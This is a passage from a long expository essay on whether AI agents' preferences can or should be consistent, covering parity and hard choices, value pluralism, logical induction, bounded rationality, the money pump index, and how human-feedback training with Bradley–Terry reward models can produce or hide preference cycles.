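Pitis's compromise is to let the influence of the agent's past preferences fade, giving up a little consistency so that its later preferences count. In one of his examples, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day off instead of constant play. With full consistency, it plays once and then works forever. If it blends 90 per cent of its inherited weights with 10 per cent of its current ones at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the agent's first-day preferences, this is worth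 3.105, compared with 3.200 for the original plan. So even with agreed weights for the agent's objectives, its designer has to decide how much its earlier preferences should constrain its later choices.

### Options that are on a par

Chang doubts that correct weights always exist. She thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. They differ in quality but are similar in overall value. For example, careers in medicine and architecture may be on a par for someone who would do well in either.

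The small-improvement test is meant to show that such options are not equally good. It does not show that they are comparable, so Chang argues for that separately in *The possibility of parity*. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary painter with hardly any talent. A series of imaginary painters, each slightly more creative than the last, could run from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they were not equally creative, they must be related in a fourth way.

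The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but a single grain is not a heap. A critic can say that "comparable" is vague in the same way, so many small changes can together make two comparable options incomparable, even if no single change seems to. This dispute matters less for an agent's preferences, because an agent that judges the options correctly will neither rank them nor be indifferent between them, whether they are on a par or incomparable. Its preferences will be incomplete in either case.

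Chang thinks the difference matters because it affects what the agent may do next. In *Human in the Loop!*, she says that an agent may flip a coin if it is uncertain which option is better, if the options are incomparable or if a vague concept leaves the answer open. If the options are on a par, how they compare does not permit a coin flip, though outside reasons such as lack of time might. In her 2025 talk, she said that people in this position either *commit* or *drift*. Someone who commits to a partner makes that partner the best person to spend their life with, while someone who drifts into the relationship chooses the partner without making them any better than the alternatives.

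She therefore proposes that AI systems should recognise these hard choices and ask a person to make them. In her view, predicting the person's choice is no substitute for asking, because the person's commitment helps to determine what they value from then on. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project she leads to build such a system. In its recruitment example, the system stops when two candidates are on a par, and the hiring committee states which values matter most for the job. The committee's answer then helps to shape the algorithm's later decisions. The project is planned for one year and uses simplified models, so it can show that such a design is possible but not how well it would work in a large organisation.

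Wang objects that many decisions leave no time to ask anyone, and that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. Wang also argues that people have relied for decades on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI systems must recognise them. Finally, flipping a coin between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona seems perfectly reasonable to Wang, even if neither city is better and they are not equally good.

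Another difficulty is whether the system should apply the committee's answer to later cases. Unless it does, it will have to ask again whenever a similar case comes up. But each answer it carries over adds a new comparison, so its preferences may gradually become complete. Chang could accept this, since the ranking would then come from people's commitments and not from weights that an engineer chose in advance.

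### Optimisers and hard choices

A system has to recognise a hard choice before it can refer it to a person. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise hard choices, because they choose by optimising several objectives at once. Neither of the two ways of doing this that he considers distinguishes hard choices from other choices.

An agent can combine its objectives into a single score, but it will then rank every pair of options or call them tied, which leaves no room for a preference gap. It can instead list the Pareto frontier, but the frontier can include pairs that are easy to rank. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on it, because the cake is better in one respect. The frontier can also include options that are exactly equal overall, such as two baskets of fruit that have different contents but the same value to a shopper, where neither basket dominates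 the other. The presence of two options on the frontier therefore doesn't show whether the choice between them is hard.

Measures of an agent's confidence don't solve the problem either. If an agent gives two actions a 50 per cent probability each, it may be uncertain which is better, indifferent between them or unable to rank them.

Wang suggests a remedy based on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury in which each juror holds one reasonable ranking of the options. An AI agent could similarly use several scoring functions with slightly different weights, and treat a choice as hard when the functions rank the options differently.

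The delivery robot's original routes illustrate this. Setting safety aside, Fast takes 10 minutes and 60 watt-hours, and Medium takes 14 minutes and 40 watt-hours. Suppose one function counts a minute as 1 watt-hour and another counts it as 6, with a lower total being better. Under the first function, Fast totals 70 and Medium 54, so Medium ranks higher. Under the second, the totals are 120 and 124, so Fast ranks higher. Because the two rankings disagree, the robot would mark the choice as hard.

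If Fast used 59 watt-hours instead of 60, the functions would still give conflicting rankings, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. But both functions would rank Medium above a route that took 9 minutes and used 100 watt-hours, even though neither route dominates the other. The robot can therefore make some easy choices that Pareto dominance alone would not settle.

Thornley uses the same structure to describe an agent with preference gaps. The structure shows that Wang's impossibility claim applies to agents that maximise a single score or just list the frontier, not to every agent built from optimisers. Wang himself considers the problem solvable in principle.

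Someone still has to choose the range of weights. If no precise weight is correct, it is hard to see why the range should end at 6 rather than 6.1. A designer can make the boundary matter less by having the agent ask for human help near it, but then has to decide where "near" begins. Even so, a range is easier to defend than a single number, because people who disagree about the best exchange rate may agree that some rates are unreasonable.

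Wang also distinguishes recognising a hard choice from resolving it. To resolve a hard choice, an agent must deliberate until it prefers one option, which requires it to revise its own objectives. He thinks no known system can do this as people do, because human designers set the rules by which a system's objectives change. An agent could still pick at random, which wouldn't resolve the choice in Wang's sense but may be enough for a delivery robot.

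### Conflicting values and consistent truths

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), Matthieu Queloz gives a different reason to doubt that values form a single system. He begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a "web of truth". For example, if New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York. An AI model that learned the first fact could infer the second and reject a claim that contradicted them. Consistency would help it fill gaps in its training data and correct errors.

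Queloz argues that values may not support such inferences. He relies on *value pluralism*, which he sets out in four claims. First, there are many distinct values, and they do not reduce to one. Second, some values conflict by their nature, as privacy and security do, so that more of one means less of the other. Third, many values have no common unit, and no general rule settles their conflicts. Fourth, truths about values need not form one consistent system.

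If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, and a careful person becomes less confident in both until they find the error. A conflict between values may involve no error. When kindness counts in favour of a lie and honesty counts against it, the person has to judge which matters more in this case. The value they override still matters, and they acknowledge this by feeling regret, apologising or making amends. A developer who removed such conflicts from a model's training data would therefore make its picture of human values less accurate.

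This is a good argument against treating every conflict of values as a mistake, but it doesn't show that an agent's preferences must be inconsistent. "Honesty counts against the lie" and "kindness counts in favour of it" do not contradict each other, and an agent that maximises a weighted sum can represent both. The lie still scores worse on honesty even when it is the best option overall, so an agent can have a complete ranking and still regret what it gave up.

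Pluralists also say that the importance of a value varies with the situation. A ranking can allow for that too, if the description of each outcome includes the features that make the difference. But such a ranking might need a separate judgement for almost every situation, and a model could not infer the missing ones from consistency alone. Queloz's argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that human values may be hard for AI systems to learn than to the claim that no ranking exists.

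Queloz also argues that AI advice can't replace a person's decision. Even if a model lists every relevant consideration and correctly predicts how the person would weigh them, the person still has to decide whether to act on the answer. He accepts that this would be true even if all values fitted together perfectly, but thinks conflicts between values leave more for the person to judge.

### What a single choice reveals

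Economists can reply that an agent can't put off every hard choice, and that whatever it does, it gives up some of one thing for another. For example, the delivery robot's choice of Medium implied that it traded energy against time at a rate of about 1.7 to 5 watt-hours per minute, even if philosophers call the two values incommensurable.

The reply matters for AI development because developers commonly use people's choices as evidence of what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this preference-based approach as dominant in the theory and practice of aligning AI with human values.

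An undominated choice among a few options fits some range of trade-off rates, unless the chosen option lies where the frontier curves inward. But it doesn't show that the agent had such a rate before choosing, or that it will use the same one again. Wang gives three explanations of why someone might choose Lisbon over Barcelona, all of which lead to the same booking. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking about the choice.

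Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what happens when researchers force people to choose between two options when their priorities conflict. They model one person as having several priorities, each with its own complete and transitive ranking. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, and the person wants both to save as many people as possible and to save their family. If forced to choose, they may choose arbitrarily, and the researcher will record a preference that the person doesn't have.

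Some priorities also concern a whole pattern of decisions. A city might want no street to carry more than its share of delivery robots. The right route for one parcel then depends on the routes of all the others. Asking about one delivery at a time can't reveal this priority, and Flanigan and Si prove that for some priorities of this kind, no number of separate comparisons would. A person's answers may also look inconsistent even when their view is consistent.

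Flanigan and Si then simulated people with conflicting priorities and had an algorithm learn their preferences. When the simulated people settled conflicts in ways the algorithm did not expect, such as at random, it learned much less accurately by some measures and slightly less accurately by others. It needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could say they were undecided. Because these people followed the researchers' own model, the result shows how much forced answers could hide, but not how often they do so with real people.

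An observer needs more than one choice to find out whether an agent has a stable exchange rate. If the robot takes Medium today and Fast tomorrow in the same circumstances, the first choice implies that a minute is worth at most 5 watt-hours and the second that it is worth at least 5. A single rate fits both choices only if it is exactly 5 watt-hours per minute, which makes the two routes equally good. If the robot flipped a fair coin each time, it would have a 1 in 512 chance of choosing the same route ten times running. Ten identical choices are therefore good evidence against a coin flip, but they aren't good evidence of a stable rate unless the observer also varies the order of the routes, because a robot that always took the first route on its list would give the same result. The observer should also vary the times and energy costs, to see whether the robot changes its choice at the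 point its supposed rate implies.

The economists' reply is more convincing when it concerns total time and energy across deliveries. The robot with two scoring functions can't rank Fast against Medium or Medium against Slow. If it picks arbitrarily for each delivery, it may mix Fast and Slow trips and waste both time and energy. It has a reason to avoid this waste even if neither scoring function is more correct.

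The robot can avoid the waste by keeping to any one rate between 1 and 6 all day, or by comparing whole plans as Thornley proposes. Either way, its trips that day will fit a single exchange rate. The next day it could choose a plan that fits a different rate, which would be wasteful only if someone cared about the two-day total.

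## What consistency can a bounded agent guarantee?

The delivery robot avoids waste if it keeps to one exchange rate between time and energy all day. A bounded agent can extend this to everything it values by giving each outcome a score. Suppose it computes the scores by one fixed rule, without randomness, and always prefers the outcome with the better score. Its preferences over outcomes are then complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. This takes very little computing power.

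The guarantee covers *evaluation*, which is how an agent ranks outcomes already in front of it, but not *choice*, because choosing well also requires finding the options and working out where each one leads.

### A single score

Suppose the robot counts 2 penalty points for each minute and 1 for each watt-hour, and prefers the lowest total. Fast gets 80 points, Slow 70 and Medium 68, and the robot ranks them the same way every time. Now suppose a map update adds a route past a school. This route takes 9 minutes, uses 40 watt-hours and has 30 near-collisions per 1,000 trips. It gets 58 points, so the robot always takes it. The robot's preferences are still consistent, even though the score leaves out safety.

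The score must also depend on the outcome, not on its description. A language model that scores written descriptions might give different numbers to "the parcel was late" and "the parcel did not arrive on time". Its ranking of the sentences would be transitive, but rephrasing one description could still reverse its preference between two outcomes. Developers can avoid this by converting each description to a standard form before scoring it, which is easy for minutes and watt-hours but difficult for free text.

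Even with a good score, the robot may choose inconsistently. Twenty parcels can be delivered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Suppose the robot starts from a random order, looks for improvements for ten seconds and takes the best one it finds. On Monday it finds a round with 900 penalty points, and on Tuesday, with the same addresses, one with 940. It would always prefer Monday's round if it compared the two, so its evaluation is consistent, but its choice depends on which rounds the search happens to find. More computing time would help, though finding the best round is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

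### Checking comparisons and probabilities

Some agents compare options pair by pair instead of giving each one a score. With 1,000 outcomes, such an agent has 499,500 pairs to compare, which takes nearly six days at one second per comparison. Checking the answers for cycles is quicker. If there are no ties, we count how many others each outcome beats, and the preferences are free of cycles if and only if all 1,000 counts are different.

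The agent could instead sort its list once and store the result. A standard sorting method needs fewer than 9,000 comparisons, and the stored ranking is transitive even if the comparisons used to produce it were not. But if those comparisons contained cycles, the final ranking depends partly on the list's starting order.

Lists become impractical when outcomes combine many features. Thirty yes-or-no features give about 1.07 billion outcomes and 5.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of outcomes. A computer checking a billion pairs per second would take 18 years to go through them. A score that adds up one weight per feature ranks all the outcomes consistently and requires storing only 30 numbers. If the value of one feature depends on another, the designer can add a weight for each of the 435 pairs of features. The agent can still score any outcome almost instantly, but finding the best one becomes NP-hard in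 general, because such scores can represent the logical puzzles that Camara uses in his proofs.

Probability judgements are harder to check than rankings. Suppose the robot can cross a river by bridge, tunnel or ferry, and each may be open or closed. It gives an 80% chance to each of three statements:

- Exactly one of the bridge and the tunnel is open.
- Exactly one of the tunnel and the ferry is open.
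- Exactly one of the bridge and the ferry is open.

Any two of these judgements are compatible, but all three together are not. At most two of the statements can be true at once, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 200%, but the robot's add up to 240%.

A set of probability judgements is consistent if a single assignment of probabilities to all the possible combinations of facts would produce every judgement in the set. Three crossings have only eight combinations, but a complete check of Cherniak's 140 beliefs would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

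No method of checking probabilities for consistency is likely to be fast in every case. Deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true together is NP-hard. If an agent gives each statement a probability of 100%, its judgements are consistent if and only if the statements can all be true together. Checking probabilities for consistency is therefore NP-hard too.

An agent can avoid the test by calculating all its probabilities from one stored list of scenarios. Suppose the robot simulates 1,000 days, of which 600 are rainy and 420 are rainy with a late parcel. It then assigns a probability of 60% to rain and 42% to rain with a late parcel. Probabilities calculated from the same list are always consistent with one another, as are rankings based on the same score. But they may be inaccurate, and an event that happens once in 10,000 days will usually be missing from the list.

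### A market in unproven statements

The list of scenarios works only if every scenario settles every question the agent might ask. It doesn't help with questions whose answers depend on calculations the agent hasn't finished. For example, someone may not know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although they could find out by calculation alone.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logical truths. If a calculation would give the digit 7, that result is a logical truth like 1 + 1 = 2, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be equally sure of both. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect estimates from a bounded computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

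Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker, which they define with an imaginary market.

1. Each day, a slow theorem-proving program adds to a list of proven statements.
2. The reasoner gives each statement a probability. This is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, see the prices and buy or sell shares. Each trader's computing time per day may grow only polynomially with the number of days so far.
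4. Each trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each way of making statements true or false that fits what the program has proven so far.
5. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values can rise without limit but never fall below some fixed loss.

A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it. Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at stake, and it gains 50 cents on every share it buys from then on. The trader exploits the reasoner, so the reasoner isn't a logical inductor.

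A trader can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the program has proven that at least one of two statements is true, but can never prove either one. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, and a share pays $1 if its statement is true, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5, and its holdings must be worth at least $10. In this way, traders that each exploit one simple pattern can together correct many inconsistencies in the reasoner's beliefs.

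Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor. Their algorithm combines the traders into one firm, adding a new trader each day and limiting how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly with the price. Without this rule, a statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Traders would buy it below 50 cents, when it would be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it would be false.

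A logical inductor reasons well in several ways because its traders can't exploit it. If a statement's price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share low and sell it high, so every price must eventually settle. For similar reasons, the settled prices must obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. If its traders can't predict the distant digits of π, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to each of those digits being a 7.

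The guarantee holds only in the limit, so an inductor may make serious errors for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every level of confidence short of certainty, how long the inductor will take to reach that confidence and stay at or above it. We could use such a program's deadlines to decide which statements have proofs, which no program can do in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory also doesn't give usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

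The guarantee also applies only to beliefs. A logical inductor doesn't choose actions or select which questions to work on. A developer who needs to know whether a particular encryption method is safe has no obvious way to direct the inductor's computation to that question.

### Learning which advice to trust

An agent can't simply take a logical inductor's probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility, because it can't reliably judge what would have happened if it had acted differently. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually gets. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each choice earns a reward between 0 and 1.

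The agent has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that each recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. To count as boundedly rational, it must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total predicted.

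An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction before each decision. The agent follows the advice of the hypothesis that bids the most, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns. If one starts with 3 units and bids 0.8 for advice that earns 0.5, it loses 0.3 each time it wins. After eight wins it has 0.6 left and can no longer bid 0.8. The agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, which shrinks over time but never stops, so even a hypothesis with a poor record eventually gets another chance.

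Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays the value of some distant binary digit of π, 0 or 1. Under ordinary decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the digits are unpredictable for the agent, it learns to take the sure payment when that payment is above 0.5 and the bet when the payment is below 0.5.

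They also prove that if one option always guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify that option, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. An agent that can always refuse to trade is therefore safe from Dutch books in the limit. But this guarantee covers only the agent's average reward. If an agent loses 1 unit on its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on, its average loss approaches zero while its total loss grows without limit.

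The theory also covers a problem that unlimited computation can't solve. An agent can take either a sure 0.5 or a box that contains 1 if the agent's own program chooses the 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew which option it would choose, it would want the other, so no agent that chooses predictably can both know the value of each option and pick the better one. The boundedly rational agent finds the box empty every time it takes it, and learns to take the 0.5.

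These results assume a numerical reward, so they help with choice but not with evaluation. The agent also considers only the present decision. Such a delivery robot would ignore how a Fast trip affects its remaining battery unless its designer made each reward account for energy use. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would make the agent's estimates coherent in the way a logical inductor's beliefs are.

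### Charging for thought

Another approach treats thinking as an action that uses resources. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the common Bayesian view that an agent should never refuse free information, and that in apparent exceptions the information isn't really free. The statistician I. J. Good applied similar reasoning to computation in *Rational Decisions* (1992, a reprint of a paper from a 1951 lecture), where he observed that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred".

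*I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) turns this into a formal theory. The agent chooses a program, and its utility depends on both the result and the time and other resources the program uses. In one example, someone without a computer is asked whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. If the number is as likely to be prime as not, a blind guess earns nothing on average, so passing is better. A test that is sure to give the right answer is worth running if it costs less than $999.

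The theory can also put a value on information that saves computation. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1 million, and its combination is a string of 40 zeros and ones. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, so anyone with time for a million attempts would pay a lot for them. The usual calculation gives these digits no value because they reveal nothing about the secret.

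Some behaviour that looks inconsistent makes sense once we account for the effort of thinking. An agent may stop reading evidence as soon as it is fairly sure, so two agents with slightly different starting opinions can read the same file from the beginning and reach opposite conclusions. At Harvard, newly hired professors enrolled in new health plans much more often than older professors switched to them, perhaps because those who already had an acceptable plan saw little reason to study the alternatives.

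But we could excuse almost any choice by assuming that more thinking would have used too many resources, just as we could explain a robot that twitches all day by assuming a suitable utility function. We can test the explanation only if we measure those resources separately, for example in seconds or watt-hours.

The agent must also decide how much to think, and that decision itself takes thought. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent already has probabilities for how long each program will run and whether its answer will be right, but they acknowledge that working these out also takes computation. To represent someone who is unsure whether a number is prime, they include impossible situations in which a prime counts as composite. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* criticises this use of probability for unfinished computations, since time-limited estimates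 can't obey the standard axioms. The theory therefore explains well why an agent should sometimes stop thinking, but it doesn't make a bounded agent fully consistent. A designer can instead set a fixed time limit, which requires no further thought from the agent but may be too long for some decisions and too short for others.

### How much an inconsistency costs

Whether an inconsistency is worth fixing depends on its size. The economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the *money pump index* to measure this for purchases. It is the amount of money a trader could extract from a consumer's inconsistent choices, as a share of what the consumer spends.

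Suppose a shopper buys these two baskets of fruit.

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $10 | $8 |

Each week, the shopper pays $2 more for the basket they choose than the other would have cost. If they always prefer more fruit or money to less, no fixed ranking of the baskets explains both purchases. A trader could make $4 by buying each basket in the week when it cost $8 and selling it to the shopper for the $10 they paid in the other week. The shopper spends $20 in total, so the index is $4/$20, or 20%. Another shopper with just as many cycles might have an index of 0.5%, and would have much less reason to change.

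We can make a similar calculation for an agent that doesn't spend money. The delivery robot wasted about 7% of its time and 11% of its energy by driving Fast in the morning and Slow in the afternoon instead of Medium both times. Neither measure includes how often the agent will face the situation, which also affects whether a repair is worthwhile.

### What holds after a finite time

A fixed score can protect an agent against the simplest money pumps, starting with its first trade. The agent accepts a swap only if what it would own afterwards, including its remaining money, scores higher than what it owns now. Its score then rises with every trade, so it can never return to the same goods with less money. Each offer requires only two evaluations.

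This rule is less reliable for bets, because the agent's probabilities may change as it thinks. An agent's estimate for a theorem might move between 30% and 50%, as in Yudkowsky's example. When its estimate is 50%, the agent may pay 45 cents for a share that pays $1 if the theorem is true. If it then sells the share for 35 cents when its estimate is 30%, it loses 10 cents, even though each trade looked good at the time. An agent that takes its probabilities from one unchanging list of scenarios can't lose money this way, but such a list can't settle unproven theorems. Finite guarantees about the quality of choices also exist for some problems. In Camara's model, for example, the greedy rule always achieves at least half the best total value.

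The definition of a logical inductor, by contrast, places no limits on its beliefs during any finite period. If we replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense, it would still satisfy the definition. The two conditions for bounded inductive rationality also place no limits on any finite number of early decisions.

A particular algorithm may do better than the definition requires. In the auction, the total of the agent's estimates can exceed the total of its rewards by at most the allowances it has handed out. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the *i*th hypothesis on the list receives an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) units at decision *n*. After 10,000 decisions, the agent has handed out about 16 units, so it has overestimated its rewards by at most about 0.0016 per decision on average.

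But an agent can make accurate estimates and still choose badly. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always bids 0.5 and delivers it, while the hundredth would deliver 0.8. The hundredth can't win an auction until its allowance adds up to more than 0.5, which takes at least 10^2,000 decisions. If the allowance shrank in proportion to 1/√*n* instead, the wait would fall to about 6 million decisions, but the limit on average overestimation after 10,000 decisions would rise to about 0.033. A designer who knows which hypotheses are most promising can shorten the wait further by putting them first.

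## Does training make preferences more consistent or less?

An engineer who writes an agent's scoring rule also decides how consistent the agent will be, but nobody writes such a rule for a large language model. Any preferences the model has come from training on text and then on feedback. On one account, training gradually makes those preferences more consistent, because inconsistency is wasteful and broad values are simpler than a long list of narrow ones. On the other, the text and the feedback conflict, and the model learns those conflicts.

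### The case for growing consistency

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways losses could make agents more coherent. An agent may notice its losses and correct itself. Its makers may correct it or select more successful versions. Or coherent agents may outcompete the rest.

In her example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The program treated the classes as worth at least $2 when it bought them and at most $1 when it gave them up.

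As Shah points out, some utility function would fit these choices, such as one that values agreeing with salespeople. Grace replies that the program's internal workings matter as well as its behaviour. She compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second couple to drive off once they settle their argument. Similarly, if the assistant really wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change, even if an observer could find a utility function that fits what it did.

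The pressure toward consistency has limits. Grace notes that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. A system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways, and no preferences, may have no reason of its own to become more consistent, though its user might. If you refuse to buy a red ball for $13 and your assistant then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have spent $2 more than you needed to.

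She also questions her own argument by asking whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become more coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and neither swap looks like a loss to it. Enough of these swaps would make any sum of money equivalent to any other. By those valuations, settling on one price for an apple is no better than adding a third price of $3, so the agent seems to have as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

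The agent can resolve the puzzle if it trusts some of its comparisons more than others. It probably prefers $2 to $1 whenever it compares them directly. If that preference is stable but the price it puts on an apple changes from day to day, it makes sense to keep the preference and revise the price. An agent that trusted all its comparisons equally would have no reason to revise one rather than another. But its developers and competitors would still prefer $2 to $1, so the puzzle weakens the argument from self-reform much more than the arguments from correction and competition.

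In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo suggests that an agent may come to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A person who dislikes litter, smog and the felling of a local wood may become an environmentalist. An AI system that values both obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in ideal circumstances. This process doesn't require the agent to suffer any losses.

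Ngo thinks the outcome depends on the balance between simplicity and *conservatism*, the tendency to keep existing values. His closest analogy in machine learning is *grokking*, in which a neural network that already does well on its training examples suddenly gets much better at new ones after further training. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which tend to generalise well. Training also produces conservatism, because each step changes the network only slightly.

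A commenter on the essay objects that an agent with three values has no reason to replace them with a fourth that generates them. It might use the fourth as a shortcut, but it would still care about the original three. Ngo replies that the original values are often incomplete. If honesty and kindness conflict and the agent has no way to choose between them, a broader value can provide one. Another commenter suggests the agent could just add an exception, such as "kindness wins in this situation".

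An agent with plenty of memory can store many exceptions. Ngo expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because neural networks are less constrained in size and data than brains, so they have less need to simplify. He also describes an opposite process, *value concretisation*, in which a system that values acquiring resources, and then trains only on tasks where money is the only resource, may end up valuing only money. He accepts that the whole account is speculative.

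### How training data and rewards introduce conflicts

A language model first learns to predict text by many writers who disagree. Writers on a luxury travel site may recommend a taxi to save ten minutes, while those on a budget travel forum recommend walking. To predict both well, the model has to learn which advice goes with which kind of page. Its answer to a traveller may depend on whether the question reads more like the luxury site or the budget forum. If the question fits both equally well and 60% of writers recommend the taxi, the best prediction gives that answer a 60% chance, so the model's advice will vary between attempts.

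Developers then reward the model for several things at once, such as accuracy, brevity and safety. They may penalise long answers heavily in programming exercises but hardly at all in conversation, which teaches the model to trade detail for brevity at two different rates. Different rates may be appropriate for the two settings, but if a user asks about a program in the middle of a conversation, either rate could reasonably apply.

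Human feedback can contain cycles for a similar reason. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. A rater might choose between two answers on accuracy if one contains an obvious error, and on length if both seem correct. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) built a model of preferences from 11,826 dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the model was not transitive.

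### Three groups of raters

Even if every rater is perfectly consistent, their pooled ratings may not be. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model* that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

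P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. As in the delivery robot example, these rankings produce a majority cycle: 67% of raters prefer X to Y, 67% prefer Y to Z, and 67% prefer Z to X.

The formula predicts 67% for X over Y only if X's score is about 0.69 higher than Y's. Y's must likewise be 0.69 higher than Z's, and Z's 0.69 higher than X's. No three numbers can satisfy all these conditions, because the differences around a circle must add up to zero. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts 50% for each pair instead of the observed 67%, however many ratings are collected.

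According to a theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the Bradley–Terry method ranks each answer by how often raters prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, provided that data is unlimited and any answer can be given any score. Raters prefer X to Y 67% of the time and X to Z 33% of the time, so X averages 50%. Y and Z also average 50%, so the method ranks all three equally.

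The equal scores are consistent because they amount to a three-way tie. Pásztor and colleagues point out that problems arise when some comparisons are missing.

| Pairs that raters compared | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| X–Y and Y–Z | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | X |
| Y–Z and Z–X | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | Y |
| Z–X and X–Y | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | Z |

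In the second row, the reward model predicts that 80% of raters would prefer X to Z, when only 33% would. Real data cover only a small fraction of the possible comparisons. If raters compared one set of pairs for a question and another set for a rephrased version, the reward model might favour X for the original wording and Y for the new one. Each ranking would be transitive, but the language model would learn to change its answer when someone rephrases the question.

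Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. Suppose the sample contains two paraphrases of X, one Y and one Z, and raters compare all the pairs equally often. Although no rater has changed their mind, Z moves from a tie to first place on average because it beats both paraphrases of X, and Y comes last because it loses to both.

Later training can magnify a small difference in scores. In the idealised case Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the language model's original chance of giving each answer by e^(βs), where *s* is the score and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. With β at 20, a lead of just 0.1 makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to its rival as before. If the scores are tied, the relative chances stay the same, so the choice between X, Y and Z depends on the text the model first learned from.

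Developers could give up the single score and use *Nash learning*, which trains a model to give answers that raters would prefer to any competing model's answers at least half the time. With our three groups, the trained model gives X, Y and Z a third of the time each. This represents the raters' disagreement better than a tie-break would, but a user who asks the same question twice will often get different answers.

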